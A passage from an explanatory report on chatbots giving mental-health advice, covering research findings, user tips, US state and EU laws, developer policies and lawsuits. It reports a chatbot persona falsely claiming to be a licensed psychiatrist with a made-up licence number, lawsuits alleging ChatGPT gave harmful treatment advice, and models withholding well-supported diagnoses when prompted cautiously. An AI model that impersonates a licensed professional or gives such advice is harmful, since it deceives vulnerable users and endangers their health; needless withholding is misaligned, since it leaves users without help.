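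Chen and colleagues suggest penalising both pushing and giving in. Their version of this did little better than penalising pushing alone (42% against 40% on persistence), perhaps because the models gave in too rarely to learn much from the penalty for it. Rewarding several qualities at once, as the coaching and intake studies did, looks more promising, though neither study measured persistence the way Chen and colleagues did.

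Schmidgall and colleagues also recommend a checklist outside the model that prevents an interview from ending until it has covered the mandatory safety questions. An ordinary safety filter, which can block a dangerous sentence, can't detect that the model failed to ask a question. The checklist suits a psychiatric intake because clinicians largely agree on what to cover, but no equivalent list exists for less defined problems, such as dreading Sundays.

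### What a user can do

OpenAI says users and developers can override most of the guidelines in its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. A specific request, such as the one at the start of this section, will probably work better than "just listen". The evidence for this is indirect. Short, specific instructions changed how models replied in the studies by Chen and colleagues and Samanta and colleagues, but the researchers put the instructions in system prompts and tested them on small models with transcripts or simulated users.

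It also makes sense to set a limit, such as five questions, and then ask for an opinion. A user who wants a breathing exercise can ask for one.

If the chatbot guesses wrong, it helps for the user to say so directly, because models lose track of the conversation less often when users make their intentions clear. The woman who dreads Sundays might write, "The length of the visits isn't the problem. I cry before I've even gone in."

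Before accepting any advice, the user can ask the chatbot what it has assumed and what information it still lacks. They can then start a new chat and put all the facts in one message, including how long the problem has lasted and what they have already tried. This would avoid the drop in performance that Laban and colleagues found when facts were spread over several turns. They didn't test personal problems, so applying their result here is a guess, but trying it takes little effort.

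If someone suspects they have a disorder, the useful facts are those a clinician would ask about, such as past periods of unusually high energy. A chatbot can help organise these into notes for an appointment without naming a disorder.

No trial has tested whether any of these steps helps distressed people. Asking for more exploration can also be a mistake, as it was for the writer with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose long talks with ChatGPT worsened their rumination. People who have just had terrible news are unlikely to begin by typing instructions, so most will get the chatbot's default response.

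## Who may offer therapy or a diagnosis through a chatbot?

A psychologist in the United States usually needs a doctorate and supervised practice, and must pass an exam, to get a licence, which a state board can later take away. Other therapists face similar rules. States license this work because clients can seldom judge a therapist's competence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) traces the state's limits on medical titles to 1980, when legislators began trying to stop people from using a trusted title to exploit others.

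A title law stops people without a licence from calling themselves psychologists, while a practice law stops them from offering to diagnose or treat mental disorders, whatever they call themselves. A general-purpose chatbot may fall under neither. If a man who wakes at four describes his nights to ChatGPT, it may suggest a cause and plan his week much as a therapist would, but OpenAI doesn't call it a therapist or sell it as a treatment.

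American states have written most of the new rules, and there is no federal statute on AI therapy. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts over 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 of them became law in 22 states.

### What the states forbid

The table summarises five state laws. The fourth column is an interpretation of their wording, which courts might read differently.

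| Law | What it forbids or requires | Who must comply | Does it cover a general-purpose chatbot? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (August 2025) | No offering of therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Any person or company | Unclear | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada (July 2025) | No claims that an AI can provide professional mental health care; no AI "specifically programmed" to provide it | AI providers | Yes for claims, probably not for ordinary conversations | $15,000 per violation |
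| Utah (May 2025) | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; limits on sharing data and on advertising | Suppliers of these chatbots | Possibly | $2,500 per violation |
| California (signed October 2025) | No wording that implies a licensed human is giving the AI's advice | Developers and deployers | Yes for claims | Not fixed in the act; licensing boards can seek injunctions |
| Colorado (August 2026) | No wording that implies an AI's output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services | Any person or company | Yes for claims | Left to consumer protection law |

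The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* comes closest to a ban on AI therapy. It defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Read literally, this could cover a chatbot that helps the sleepless man worry less. But the act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and don't "purport to offer" therapy, and OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT. The state's regulator could reply that ChatGPT, unlike a self-help book, can ask a user questions and then tell him what is wrong with him.

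Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for scheduling and billing, and to keep notes if the client consents to its use in recorded sessions. But they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or write treatment plans that they haven't reviewed.

Three states passed similar laws in 2026. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, describes Rhode Island's law as copying the structure of the Illinois act almost word for word. According to DHInsights (2026), Vermont's law also allows services that are part of approved research, an exception the Illinois act lacks. In Maine, the sponsor's party announced that the bill would keep "chatbots, such as ChatGPT" from replacing therapists (Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*). As introduced, the Maine Legislature's *LD 2082*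 was narrower. It prohibited offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, so a company could still say that it isn't offering therapy. The governor signed an amended version in April.

### Laws about what a chatbot claims to be

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars a company from stating or implying that its AI is a therapist, and from offering an AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a human did it. A start-up that puts "you are a cognitive behavioural therapist" in a system prompt has probably broken the second rule. The rule doesn't cover a user who types the same words into ChatGPT, because it applies to the provider, and OpenAI built the model for general use.

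It is less clear whether Nevada's law covers a chatbot that names a disorder without claiming any qualification. The law also bans implicit claims, so a regulator might argue that "you have major depression" implies an ability to diagnose. But the company must have "knowingly" caused or programmed the system to make the claim, and an unplanned sentence from a general-purpose chatbot may not meet that test.

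The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) has no such condition. It applies to an AI product's advertising and "functionality", and counts each forbidden term as a separate violation. However, the forbidden terms are those that imply a licensed human is giving the advice. A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI and then tells the man he is depressed has not implied that.

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter Californian bill, SB 903, in 2026. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*).

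At least two of the state laws that news reports often call bans on AI therapy chatbots are narrower than that. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee's law, as Moen describes it, covers only advertising or representing an AI as a qualified mental health professional. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* stops therapists from handing therapy over to an AI. It also forbids companies to claim that their AI provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services, or that users have the confidentiality they would have with a therapist, but companies can still offer the conversations without these claims.

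Two other laws from 2026 regulate what chatbots claim about themselves. Idaho prohibits them from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Nebraska's law applies to any conversational AI service, so it clearly covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a service must disclose that it is an AI and may not present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. A general assistant can meet both conditions with a sentence or two, without otherwise changing its replies.

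### What a reasonable person would believe

Utah permits and regulates mental health chatbots. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a mental health chatbot meets two conditions. It holds conversations similar to those a person would have with a licensed therapist, and either its supplier represents that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or "a reasonable person would believe" that it can.

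This last phrase matters for general-purpose chatbots because a disclaimer doesn't settle what a reasonable person believes. A regulator could cite the number of adults who already use AI for mental health advice. OpenAI could reply that people also ask search engines about depression without believing that a search engine treats it. If the regulator won, ChatGPT could still give advice in its first reply, but OpenAI would have to remind Utah users who return after seven days away that ChatGPT is an AI, and could not use what they typed to choose advertisements.

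Utah also gives a supplier accused of unlicensed practice a defence if it has created, documented and followed a suitable policy (Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots*). The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists in development and keeps the chatbot consistent with clinical best practices. Since exploring before advising is widely taught as good practice, this may be the closest any of these laws comes to a rule about when to advise. But the defence is voluntary, and the statute doesn't list what best practice includes.

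### When software becomes a medical device

Under US federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention mainly from labels, advertising and other claims. An app marketed as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, and its maker may need to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The same model sold as an assistant that can discuss anything is generally not a device, even if millions of people talk to it about depression.

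The FDA doesn't enforce its device rules against low-risk "general wellness" products, such as apps that claim only to help people relax or manage stress. It reissued its guidance on these products in January 2026.

An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. Its members considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes for depression, and then riskier versions, including one sold without a prescription. The FDA had not then authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The committee only gives advice, and the meeting was about products that claim to treat a disorder, so it did little to settle ChatGPT's regulatory status.

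European law reaches much the same result. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's "intended purpose" by what the manufacturer writes on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. According to its preamble, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a health care setting, and neither is software for wellbeing. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is a medical device, and an outside body must usually assess it before sale.

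Intended purpose works less well as a test for a chatbot, whose purpose changes with each message, than for a thermometer, where it is sensible because the device does one thing. The test also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that tests its product on depressed people and advertises the result takes on duties it could avoid by making no claim.

Colorado's law exempts products that the FDA has authorised for delivering behavioural health interventions, but only if they don't "diagnose or treat mental health disorders". Oddly, a chatbot that the FDA cleared to treat depression would seem not to qualify for the exemption. It could still operate in the state, but its maker would have to be careful about calling it psychotherapy.

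### What psychologists and developers advise

In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association advised the public not to rely on general-purpose chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment. It also asked legislators to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to close gaps in the FDA's oversight. The advisory has no legal force, and its advice may be of little use to people who can't get an appointment with a therapist.

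Developers' own rules also restrict professional advice. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, after some users took the policy to mean that it would stop answering health questions. The policy mainly governs what customers do with the model. ChatGPT can still tell someone at home how to deal with panic attacks, although a clinic may not use it to give patients tailored advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

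Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 classes therapy and mental health guidance as high-risk. A business that uses Claude to give consumers such guidance must have a qualified professional review it first, and must disclose that it uses AI. Advice on sleep or stress is exempt, so a business could give sleep tips without that review to a man who wakes at four in the morning, although his sleeplessness might be a sign of depression. Google's policy on prohibited uses, as of December 2024, bars misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health.

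All three policies put most of the responsibility on whoever builds or uses a product. When a person talks directly to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, no professional reviews the reply.

### Cases in court

In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.ai under the state's existing Medical Practice Act. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator opened a conversation with "Emilie", a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment.

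When he asked if the character could do the assessment itself, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It later said it had a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. By then, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

Emilie's suggestion of an assessment was a reasonable next step, though a therapist might object that she raised depression too soon, before asking how long the man had felt this way. The state's case depends on her claim to be a licensed doctor, and under the Medical Practice Act it need not prove that she injured anyone. If she had said that she was an AI and then immediately diagnosed him, the state's case would have been harder to prove, even though his treatment would have been worse.

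*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five companion and role-playing sites besides Character.ai also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter chose characters that played doctors, or wrote a description to create such a character, so the results don't show how often a general-purpose assistant would do the same.

Several lawsuits now accuse ChatGPT itself of practising without a licence. One claims it broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026)). In another, parents allege that it designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If a court accepts this argument, companies could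 be liable for what a general assistant does, whatever they call it, and this would matter more than most of the new statutes.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). These claims don't depend on whether a conversation was therapy.

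### Accountability against access

Supporters of the new laws mostly argue that chatbots can deceive people and can't be held accountable as therapists can. A client can report a therapist's reckless advice to a board that can end the therapist's career, but a chatbot has no licence for a board to revoke. The head of the Illinois regulator says people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", not from programs that draw on all corners of the internet (Open Minds, *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, 2025). A Colorado senator pointed to lawsuits over deaths and to AI products that claim to offer low-cost care (Colorado House Democrats).

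The case for banning chatbots from deceiving users is strong. Nobody benefits from a false licence number, and users lose nothing if chatbots can't give one. The case for banning AI therapy altogether is weaker, partly because its supporters don't argue only from safety. The stated aims of the Illinois act include protecting the jobs of the state's mental health providers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). That aim is legitimate, but it doesn't help people on waiting lists for care.

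Critics argue that bans deprive people of help. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that Nevada could deny its residents a "safe and effective treatment". The evidence from trials does not support a claim that strong, though a moderately useful product might still be better than no treatment.

A more serious objection is that the bans target the wrong products. Therabot, the chatbot that Dartmouth tested in a randomised trial, was built to provide therapy, so a ban on AI therapy applies to it. ChatGPT has far more users but may escape the ban because nobody sells it as a treatment. A ban could therefore push people from tested products towards untested ones. No study has measured whether this has happened in Illinois or Nevada.

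Extending the rules to general assistants, as supporters might propose, would be difficult. A state ban on discussing distress would stop ChatGPT even from comforting someone after a bad day, and would probably lead to more abrupt referrals. President Trump has also warned states not to regulate AI.

### Whether any rule covers timing

None of these laws states how much a chatbot must know about a person before it gives advice. Gluck and Fryc, who track chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, sort the bills into six areas: transparency, age checks, content safety, professional licensing, data protection and liability. The list has no separate category for rules about when a chatbot may give advice, though such rules could fit under content safety.

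The Illinois act treats questions and advice alike, because its definition of "therapeutic communication" includes trying to understand or reflect a client's thoughts as well as offering guidance. A licensed therapist may not let a chatbot ask a client "What are the nights like?" or give the client eight sleep tips. Colorado allows both if the therapist takes part in real time. Its exemption for wellness tools excludes any that diagnose, whether they do so after 60 careful questions or a single message.

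The rules that come closest to governing a particular moment in a conversation are about suicide. Moen counts 12 laws in 11 states that require companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's definition of a companion chatbot includes systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which might cover ChatGPT. These laws require a referral but do not require the chatbot to find out what the user means, so a company may find it safest to show a helpline number at once.

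The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to have enough information to support a diagnostic statement or recommendation before making it. A psychologist who diagnosed depression from one typed sentence would risk a complaint, but the code doesn't bind a chatbot or the company that runs it.

Legislators would find it hard to write this rule into a statute because even clinicians disagree about whether advice came too soon, whereas an inspector can spot a false title in one sentence. A strict rule might also make chatbots withhold well-supported diagnoses, as some models did in Safe-Psych when given the cautious prompt. A state could instead require companies to test how often their chatbots name a disorder on too little information and publish the results. For general-purpose chatbots, those results would be more informative than another disclaimer.
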